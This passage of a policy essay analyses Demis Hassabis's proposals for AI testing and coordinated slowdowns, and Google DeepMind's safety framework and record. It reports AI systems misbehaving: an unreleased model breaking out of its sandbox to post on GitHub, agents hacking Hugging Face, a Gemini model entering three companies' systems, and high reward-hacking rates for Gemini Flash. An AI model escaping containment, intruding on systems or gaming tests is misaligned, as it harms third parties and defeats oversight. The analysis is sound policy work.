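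Hassabis would apply the tests to models from any country, whether open or closed. Testing before release is especially valuable for an open model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But a Chinese developer that publishes its weights may have no American sales to lose. Thomas would bar American businesses from using any open model that was not on a register of models that had passed. This rule would reach most companies, but it would not stop a criminal from running an unregistered model on his own computers.

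Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking abilities and far worse biological and nuclear ones. American testing cannot prevent that by itself, but it could give other countries a working set of tests to copy, which would be easier to negotiate over than the undefined "minimum standards" he had asked for in January.

### Models that nobody releases

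The proposed process would begin 30 days before a model's release, but a model can do harm long before then. Kahn describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July. The company was testing an unreleased model inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its computer system, when the model received conflicting instructions about where to post a result. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then broke out and posted the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were also taking part in an evaluation, not serving customers.

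Hassabis's essay partly covers this. Better internal cyber-security might contain a model during training, and he wrote that the scheme "could be ratcheted up". But a lab that kept Kestrel for its own researchers would never have to share it, because there would be no release. Compulsory tests might even encourage labs to do this. A lab could use its best model to build the next one and sell the public a weaker model that would pass the tests easily.

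This is the most serious gap in the plan, because recursive self-improvement, one of the dangers Hassabis names, would happen inside the labs. Two proposals could close the gap. Thomas wants models to pass safety tests before a developer uses them internally, and would let examiners audit the whole process from the choice of training data onwards. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that guarantee access to internal systems, so that a lab cannot quietly withdraw it. Either change would require the labs to give up far more secrecy than a test before release would, and they might well be less enthusiastic about it.

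### Is wrong regulation worse than none?

At a summit in Dublin on October 14, Hassabis, by then the lab's chair, said that some sort of international standards body would eventually be necessary but had to be nimble enough not to stifle innovation. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) quotes him as wanting a "certification process that is proportionate with the risks" and that can change quickly as the technology does.

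The next week Hassabis seemed much less keen on regulation. The Free Press Journal quoted his remark in the WSJ Magazine profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and thought it was hard to reconcile with his warnings in Dublin. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the same profile, gives more context. He was objecting to hurried laws, which he thought were almost certain to be wrong while people did not yet understand the technology well.

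On that reading, the two statements are compatible, because Hassabis dislikes detailed laws that Congress would take years to correct but likes tests that experts can rewrite every quarter. At Stanford, he had also asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). His July plan also delays compulsory testing until the tests have been shown to work.

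The October remark weakens the case for the July plan. In the essay, Hassabis wrote that advances in AI were "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and called for urgent action. If understanding is falling further behind, a rule postponed until it catches up may never be made. Requiring a company to have a certificate before it can sell in the United States is also regulation, even if he prefers another name for it, and the early versions will contain mistakes.

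Whether a mistaken rule is worse than none depends on the mistake. If the body wrongly holds back a harmless model for a month, the company loses some money. If it passes a dangerous model and customers trust that model more than they would have without a test, the rule has made things worse, although without a rule the dangerous model would have been released anyway. The slogan that a mistaken rule is worse than none is more useful to people who want no rules at all than to Hassabis, who thinks AGI could arrive within three years and go badly wrong. For someone with that view, a clumsy test that he can improve later should usually be better than no test.

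### Where the plan stood in December

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end". Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a FINRA-style AI regulator under the SEC.

The administration then turned to a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to put controls on its models during training and deployment, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to have an independent committee of its board review the audits. Trump called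 the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The accord goes further than Hassabis's plan by covering training as well as release, but it is weaker in most other respects. It has no common test that every model must pass, and nobody outside the company can stop a release. Each company also hires its own auditor, and a lab that thinks its auditor is too strict can look for another one. That arrangement is much closer to the old credit-rating system than a single Standards Body would be.

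On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. There was no public sign of the standards body that Hassabis had wanted operating by then.

The plan could still return. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. One of its vice chairs, Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. Hassabis could answer that his plan exempts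 small developers, and Thomas adds that the cost of taking part would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Congress is a bigger obstacle. Thomas thinks the president could start a voluntary version alone, using the Defense Production Act to protect cooperating companies from competition law. Making the tests compulsory as Thomas describes would take legislation, and when Hassabis published his essay, Congress had passed no significant law regulating AI.

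## Would they slow down, and on what condition?

Hassabis has said he could support a pause in AI development if every company and every country took part. Emily Chang raised the subject in a Bloomberg interview at Davos on 20 January 2026, where he also asked for worldwide minimum standards. He thought a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be useless if the rest of the world carried on.

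### The conversation with Amodei

In his session with Amodei that day, Hassabis also said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace", slower even than his own forecast of five to ten years, so that society could get AI right. He said this would require coordination. The World Economic Forum's transcript ends his answer there, but in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) he adds that such coordination "is hard".

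Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. He then asked why the industry couldn't slow down to match it. "Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes, the moderator. Amodei replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

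Both men wanted more time, Amodei through his proposed ban on chip sales to China and Hassabis through an understanding between countries. According to Digital Watch's summary, both called for chip restrictions, but in its transcript only Amodei does.

They also disagreed about how long governments had. Hassabis said that week that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, while Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A treaty that takes four years to negotiate could be in force in time if AGI is eight years away, but not if it is two years away. A worldwide condition was therefore more reasonable on Hassabis's January forecast than on his October forecast of AGI in two to three years.

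At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said, adding that it would be better for the world. She told the two men that they could do something about it.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2026

By then, people had been asking the labs to slow down for almost three years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders, which is close to Hassabis's later condition. The next month, Google instead merged its two AI labs to speed up its work. The extinction statement that Hassabis and Legg signed in May did not call for a slowdown.

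Employees of the frontier labs made a smaller request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to be able to slow down later if it had to, but did not ask it to slow down yet. This made the letter much easier to sign. More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, and 1,386 had signed by mid-September.

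Legg was among them, as were Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment. Sekhon wrote that people could manage the risks of an "intelligence explosion" only if they built these tools before they needed them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

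OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter as companies. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes statements from both but none from Google, and early reports of the best-known signatories did not mention Hassabis. These omissions are weak evidence that he disagreed, since two weeks earlier he had proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the letter, cited him as supporting the ability to slow down.

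Google's employees were also less likely to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its workforce on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The differences may partly reflect how the organisers found people, because a letter that spreads among friends collects more names where it starts.

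### What Hassabis endorsed in September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said he had changed his mind mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

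Amodei's plan has three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like employees have, so they could watch how it trained its models as well as test the results. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

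Hassabis responded on X that evening. In his post, quoted in the Tribune's *Direction is correct*, he wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", that the details needed working through, and that this was also why he had proposed a standards body.

On its face, this was a significant change from January, when he had said that a pause by the whole West would be useless without the rest of the world. Now he supported a plan in which democracies would slow down before China had agreed to anything. But his post was only three sentences long, and he may have meant to support only the plan's general direction.

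Amodei accepted that China limited how far the democracies could slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his rule that democracies can give up no more time than their lead over authoritarian countries. Hassabis had estimated in January that the best Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind, according to Stellar Moments. If both sides normally advance at the same speed and the Western labs drop to half speed, China catches up after a year. In that year the Western labs make six months of progress, so they have delayed AGI by six months. Stopping completely would use up the lead in six months and produce the same delay.

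Amodei wanted more than six months. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, which helps explain why he also wanted to widen the lead with chip controls and better protection against theft. But the six-month figure depends on Chinese labs keeping their speed if the West slowed down. Hassabis said in the same interview that these labs had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier, and that DeepSeek had relied partly on the outputs of Western models. If followers depend on the leader's work, slowing the leader slows them too. Hassabis's account of China therefore implies that a pause by the West would gain at least several months, which would be useful.

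Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's refusal affected the plan's second step as well as its third. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination between labs would need government support, and it was unclear whether competition authorities would allow them, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

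### Is the problem trust or temptation?

A lab that says "we will pause if you do" may break its promise because it doesn't trust the others, or because it would rather win while they pause. A simple game shows why the difference matters. Google and a rival each decide whether to pause or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to Google and the second is its value to the rival.

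| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Google pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| **Google races** | x, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that a lab does worst by pausing alone. Everything else depends on x, the value of racing while the other lab pauses.

If x is 3, both labs prefer a joint pause to winning. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If Google thinks its rival will pause with probability p, then pausing is worth 4p to Google on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is more than two thirds. Google might sincerely want the pause and still race if it thinks there is only a 60% chance that its rival will keep its word. If inspections raised that to 90%, pausing would be the better choice.

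If x is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however much Google trusts its rival. Even if inspectors proved that the rival had stopped all its training, Google would still do better by racing. Promises alone fail, so the labs need a penalty for breaking them. For example, if a government shut a cheating lab out of a market worth 2, x would fall back to 3.

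Inspection can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the labs can react to what the inspectors find. If the numbers are monthly values during a twelve-month pause, with x still at 5, each lab gets 48 when both keep their word. If Google cheats from the start and its rival finds out after t months and starts racing too, Google gets 5t + 2(12 − t). That is more than 48 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. Quick detection therefore removes most of the temptation to cheat, though the temptation returns near the end of the pause, when a cheat has little left to lose. In a fast takeoff, a one-month head start might decide the outcome, and detection would come too late.

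Hassabis's statements don't all fit the same game. When he says that a slower pace would be better for the world and that he could support a pause if everyone joined, he implies that x is below 4 and the obstacle is trust. But at Stanford he called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, which puts x above 4. He was probably describing his own wishes in the first case and companies' incentives in the second. A scientist might value a joint pause more than winning, while his employer, which would collect the profits, values winning more. Trump's remark also implies a very high x for the United States. Verification would probably be enough for Hassabis, but not for Google or Washington, so a workable agreement would need penalties too.

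Amodei came closer to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, where he wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposed five elements that any effective law should contain at a minimum.

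### Leaders, followers and inspectors

The two labs are equals in the table, but a joint pause is worse for a lab that is behind, because it has to stay behind. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto thought it would be hard for any other lab to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. An agreement that froze the ranking would therefore have been worse for Google than for the leader, so Hassabis's support is slightly better evidence of sincerity than the leader's would be. But an agreement that slowed only the most advanced labs would have suited Google very well.

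*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that allows for this kind of gap. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up ("Subversion"). According to the newspaper, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. If that is right, showing Chinese officials what went wrong at Hugging Face might do more for a joint slowdown than another export ban, although a ban could still gain time.

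Inspectors would also need something to measure. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not reliably detect tests from a distance. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but, as The New Indian Express observes, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

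Evaluators inside a lab could tell the difference because they could see what its engineers were running. This is the best reason to start with Amodei's first step, which would make a pause among participating labs much easier to verify. But it would do little about China unless Beijing also let evaluators in, and Hassabis's condition in January covered every country.

### Does a promise like this cost anything?

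A leader can look responsible by offering to stop on a condition that nobody will ever meet. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it was still not in force. Hassabis's January condition was stricter, because it covered companies as well as countries. David Sacks put the objection more bluntly to OpenAI and Anthropic, daring them to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the whole campaign was a bid to capture their regulators or a trick before the midterm elections.

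The usual reply is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company. If Google stopped training for two years, its competitors would carry on, and some of its best researchers would probably join them. AGI might then arrive at almost the same date, from a developer less worried about it.

But the reply assumes that the lab is more careful, which every lab can claim about itself. It also assumes that a lab has to be in front to influence the others. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, according to thezvi. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon become more interested in it. With its money, Google could survive a few months in second place better than almost any rival.

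The reply is weakest against measures that would barely slow a lab down. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would accept them too. According to thezvi, Altman also said on a podcast that summer that OpenAI had halted at least some of its work to deal with misbehaving models. In his post, Hassabis did not promise to admit evaluators or mention a pause at Google. He no longer ran the lab by then and may not have been able to commit it to anything, and a company can delay a model without telling the public.

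Hassabis could also have been more exact about his condition for slowing down. His July proposal included a coordinated slowdown, but he did not say which test result would trigger it, how long it would last or what proof of compliance he would accept from a rival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, complained that the proposal had no plan for what to do once tests showed that models were dangerous (quoted in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). That is a little unfair, because the coordinated slowdown was such a plan, though an incomplete one.

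Google could answer those questions by signing a commitment that takes effect only when four named competitors sign the same text, if competition law allows it. Google would not have to slow down unless the others did, so the argument that slowing down would hand them the lead would not apply. If the competitors refused, Google would have lost nothing, and everyone would know which labs had turned down an offer to stop.

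## Has Google DeepMind acted as its leaders advise?

Google DeepMind has a written policy on when it would hold a model back. All four versions date from Hassabis's time as chief executive and cover precautions he recommends to everyone, such as testing models before release and guarding them against theft. The policy is the best evidence of how far the company has turned his warnings into rules for itself.

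### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, on 17 April. The lab decides in advance which abilities would make a model severely dangerous, tests for them as its models improve, and adds safeguards when a model has them. It calls these abilities Critical Capability Levels.

| Danger | What a model at the critical level can do | Recommended security |
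|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Give people with modest resources enough help to cause severe extra harm | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Give enough help with major attacks to cause severe extra harm | Level 2+ |
| Manipulation | Systematically change what people believe and do when the stakes are high, causing severe extra harm | Level 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | Level 3 |
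| Automated AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels indicate how hard it should be to steal a model's weights, and they roughly follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google added Level 2+ to guard against dishonest employees and well-funded groups other than states. It accepts that state hackers might want a model that is very good at cyber attacks, but recommends only Level 2+ for such a model because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

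The lab tests each new frontier model against these levels before releasing it outside Google. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that a model can't become dangerous between full assessments. For example, if a score of 80 on a biology test marks the critical level, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the lab repeats the assessment every four months, the alert threshold has to be 60 or lower. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, a model that scored 59 would trigger no alert but could reach 99 before the next assessment. Google DeepMind writes that it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up.

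When a model crosses an alert threshold, the lab works out how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, engineers might train it to refuse dangerous requests, check who its users are and monitor what they ask for. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. The lab also writes a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body must accept before the model is released.

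Google DeepMind does not name that body. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, which the outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". It is therefore hard to tell whether anyone could stop a release that Google's senior executives wanted.

The framework covers some models that are never released to the public. If a model becomes good enough at AI research, the lab has to accept a safety case before using it for high-risk work inside Google, such as automating AI research. This partly fills a gap in Hassabis's July plan, under which a lab could avoid testing by not releasing its best model.

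But Google requires the safeguards against misuse and loss of control only for using a model. To develop it further, Google only has to keep the weights secure enough. If a future Gemini could do all the work of a Google research team, Google would need internal approval to give it that work, but could keep training the model in the meantime. Hassabis originally planned to stop at about that point and let scientists study the system.

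### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer with such a policy. That version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0, which added harmful manipulation.

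Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation to Level 2+ and introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for dangers that are significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when the lab "cannot rule out" that it could undermine human control, given how well it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight. The lab must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside Google, and add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if the risk is too high. These rules replaced an exploratory section on misalignment, and autonomy is no longer a separate category.

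Most of these changes made the policy stricter or more detailed, but reviewers think it became weaker on pausing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, says that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

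### The clauses about other developers

Several clauses in the framework refer to what other companies do. Google DeepMind writes that certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends Level 4 security but stresses that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". These clauses describe when precautions work, but do not by themselves exempt Google from taking them.

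Two other clauses do give Google some freedom. It can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. When it judges whether a release is safe enough, it can also consider whether a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

Suppose a terrorist has a 50% chance of tricking a rival's public model into helping them, and a 10% chance of tricking Google's new model. If the two models fail independently, a terrorist who tries both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, so Google's release adds only five percentage points. But if eight more labs each release a model as safe as Google's for the same reason, the probability rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 81%, with each lab adding no more than five points. The real increase would be smaller, because a trick that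 works on one model often works on others.

The framework is consistent with Hassabis's view that a pause by one company would be useless. It is less consistent with his complaint about the race, because its clause letting a lab match its rivals' security allows the least careful developer to lower everyone else's standards.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025, it called the safety commitments that companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 "an important step". On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

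In Seoul, Google had promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to give a model to a limited group, collect feedback and improve it. But as TIME pointed out, Google had already offered this model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, because it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

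Google published a model card, its usual summary of a model's abilities and tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The eight-page card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April the company added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The tests showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

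On 29 August a group of British parliamentarians accused the lab of a "troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI UK is a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, and the campaign's website now lists 63, including a former defence secretary, Des Browne. The signatories wanted Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

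A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments." The spokesperson named three private testers and said that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had also examined the model. But Google gave the institute access only after the release.

The accusation about the timing of the tests is fairly weak. Google says it tested the model itself before release, and it had promised to use outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, claims only that the company broke the "spirit" of that commitment. The accusation about outsiders is much stronger. Google had promised to explain their role, but it did not answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British institute had taken part. It answered five months after the release, in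 an email to a magazine.

Other labs were no better. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, which it released in February 2025, and xAI had published nothing on Grok 4 when the letter appeared. But Google fell well short of the outside testing before release that Hassabis proposed about 16 months later.

The company has since improved in some ways. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) extended its partnership with the British institute from testing to joint research, and promised to share models, data and ideas. Version 3.1 of the framework counts any release outside Google as an external deployment, and lets the lab skip the full assessment only for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google could no longer avoid that assessment by calling a release to the general public "experimental".

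Google DeepMind also lists a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro on its website, but gives no publication date, so the listing doesn't show whether Google published it any faster than the report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians had asked for a deadline for publishing such reports, but the framework sets none for Gemini 3, the newer Gemini 4 models or any later model.

### The test in May 2026

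In May 2026 a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cyber-security test by the outside firm Irregular. Irregular told Google at the end of July, after discovering that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Google informed the three companies but made no public announcement. The Wall Street Journal first reported the incident, and Google confirmed it on 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of it.

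Google told the Guardian that it hadn't needed to disclose the incident because the model did no damage (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026)). It also said its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model had stopped by itself in each case (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)). A spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

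This is a reasonable defence against the charge of a cover-up, because the people most affected knew. Google didn't break its framework either, because it says there only that it aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk that the lab hasn't dealt with.

But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents from Irregular's tests, so competition did not force Google to stay silent. If the model did stop each time, Google had better news to report than Anthropic, whose model carried on after identifying the companies as real. A full account would have let outside researchers learn from the incidents and check whether the model stopped each time.

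On 12 September, when Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Google had known about its own incident for about six weeks. Hassabis no longer ran the lab and may not have known about the incident. In October he called such hacks "early warning shots", but people outside a company can't learn much from a hack that it keeps private.

### How outsiders rate the lab

The July index gave Google DeepMind a C, with a score of 2.01 out of 4.3. That put it third of nine companies, behind Anthropic at 2.66 and OpenAI at 2.28. Its best grade was a B- for sharing information, and its worst was a D for "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. No company got higher than a D+ in that category.

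The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that Google DeepMind answered. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew about against fixed standards, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

Google DeepMind scored 1.76 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), a quarter of a point more than a year earlier. OpenAI gained 0.18 and Anthropic 0.02. The institute has changed some of the indicators and reviewers since its earlier editions, so small changes in score mean little. But Google DeepMind's gain is some evidence that its practices were not simply getting worse.

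The method has serious limits, several of which the institute admits. The institute relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, and it can't verify what they say or observe important things such as how well they guard their weights. A secretive lab with good security might therefore get a worse grade than an open one with bad security. Because each area counts equally, a company with five Bs and an F for existential safety would average 2.5, enough for second place. The evidence also predates the news about the May test.

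The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer either, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it took part in the institute's own survey. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (Future of Life Institute). That overstates what Google's framework allows, since the lab must still judge the remaining risk acceptable. His claim is better supported if he means that Google could lower its standards because a rival had.

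The institute recommends that Google DeepMind say who can stop a release, appoint an executive responsible for risk, make its danger thresholds measurable and accept an independent audit. It also wants the company to support public policies that match its leaders' statements on safety. Google may soon accept an audit, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

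A newer tracker compares how models behave instead of what companies publish. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched it in December 2026, covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon best resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

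Across 25 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a good score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, 62.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%. The comparison may be harsh because Flash is Google's cheaper line, but businesses use cheap models for a great deal of work. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

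Google DeepMind can therefore be among the best labs at one kind of safety and among the worst at another. Customers will also pay for resistance to prompt injection, because they don't want a malicious web page to take over their assistant. That gives Google a good commercial reason to work on the problem, whatever its leaders believe about AGI.

### Competition, or warnings that cost little?

One explanation for the company's behaviour is that competition makes even a cautious lab less careful. If so, Google should fall short of its leaders' advice mainly where a precaution would slow it down or lose it customers. Much of the record fits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the British institute had tested it, while boasting that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". It wrote clauses that let it take rivals' weaker safeguards into account, and it dropped its pledge not to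 build weapons while arguing that democracies had to stay ahead.

The other explanation is that the warnings have required little of the company, and that it ignores them when they become inconvenient. If so, we would expect it to neglect even easy precautions, and it has. Google says the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro were finished before the release, so publishing the results that day would hardly have delayed it. Naming the testers would have taken one sentence, and a public statement about the May test would not have slowed Gemini at all.

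Disclosure can hurt a company, because competitors can use bad test results to win sales and a public admission can attract lawsuits. Large companies in any industry also tend to say as little as possible about their mistakes. That habit probably explains Google's silences better than the race to AGI does, and it is consistent with everyone at DeepMind being sincere.

Hassabis has also supported rules that could be expensive for Google. His July plan would eventually let an outside body keep a Gemini model off the American market. But any losses would come later and fall on every lab. Google's record is poor on the precautions it could have taken alone and almost for free, which are a better test of how much influence his warnings have inside the company.

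## What changed when Hassabis gave up running the lab?

As chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis could order the lab to act on his warnings, unless Pichai overruled him. He gave up that power on 5 August 2026.

### The memos of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis described the new arrangement the same way in their memos to staff that day. Hassabis handed over the daily running of the lab to have "time and space to focus on the big picture". As chair, he would work with Pichai on AGI strategy, advise the lab's leaders and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app.

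Pichai wanted Google to accelerate and "continue to move fast". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right". The contrast was only partial, since Hassabis also praised the progress on Gemini 4 and expected Google to lead, while Pichai called shaping the future of AGI "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity".

Pichai thought Google could do both, and he gave the two jobs to different people. The split makes sense for talking to governments, which takes more time than the head of a frontier lab can spare, but it works less well for safety, because whoever runs the training also decides how long to test a model and when to release it. In his own memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that the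 lab "must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

### A bad summer for Gemini

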